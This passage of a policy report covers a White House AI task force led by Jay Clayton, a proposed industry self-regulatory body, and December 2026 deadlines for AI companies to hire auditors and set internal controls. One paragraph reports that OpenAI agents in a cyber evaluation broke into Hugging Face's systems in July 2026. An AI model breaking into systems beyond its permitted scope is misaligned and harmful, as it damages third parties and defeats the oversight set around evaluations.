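The administration set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to put the accord into practice. In mid-October, *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the group had formally adopted its charter. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the force had told AI laboratories to report incidents and warned them that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

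Clayton may also let the industry create a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. Such bodies are common in American finance, where they write detailed rules and discipline their members under a government agency's supervision. Clayton knows the model because he once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission. A body like this could compare the companies' frameworks every year if its members gave it that power and the government were willing to step in when they protected each other.

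On 3 December officials met the companies again, with SpaceX now representing xAI, and agreed on dates. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* carries the terms that the White House announced:

- By 31 December 2026, each company forms its internal team, hires an external auditor and announces how it will introduce its controls.
- By 31 January 2027, the companies have minimum internal standards for those controls.
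- By the same day, they "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the accord.

The signatories will coordinate this work through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, as Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* reported. This may involve Microsoft and Amazon, which belong to the forum but are outside the accord. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* did not list Nvidia or xAI as members that summer, so they may have to join or find another way to take part.

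A series of incidents in 2026 was a more immediate cause than Paris, which had very little to do with this. In July, agents that OpenAI was running in a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of the model-hosting company Hugging Face, as METR described in a report the following month. The accord's clause about models breaking into computer systems addresses this kind of event. Vance's colleagues could want such a clause without changing their minds about regulation. The companies had their own reasons to accept it, since state laws were already coming into force and a voluntary federal scheme might persuade Congress not to go further.

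The December meeting is still the closest any government has come to the follow-up that was missing in February 2025. Officials brought the companies together, went through what they had agreed to and set dates for the next steps, which is roughly what the French could have done with the Seoul commitments. But the companies' own directors will conduct the January reviews, and the terms the White House announced do not require them to publish their findings.
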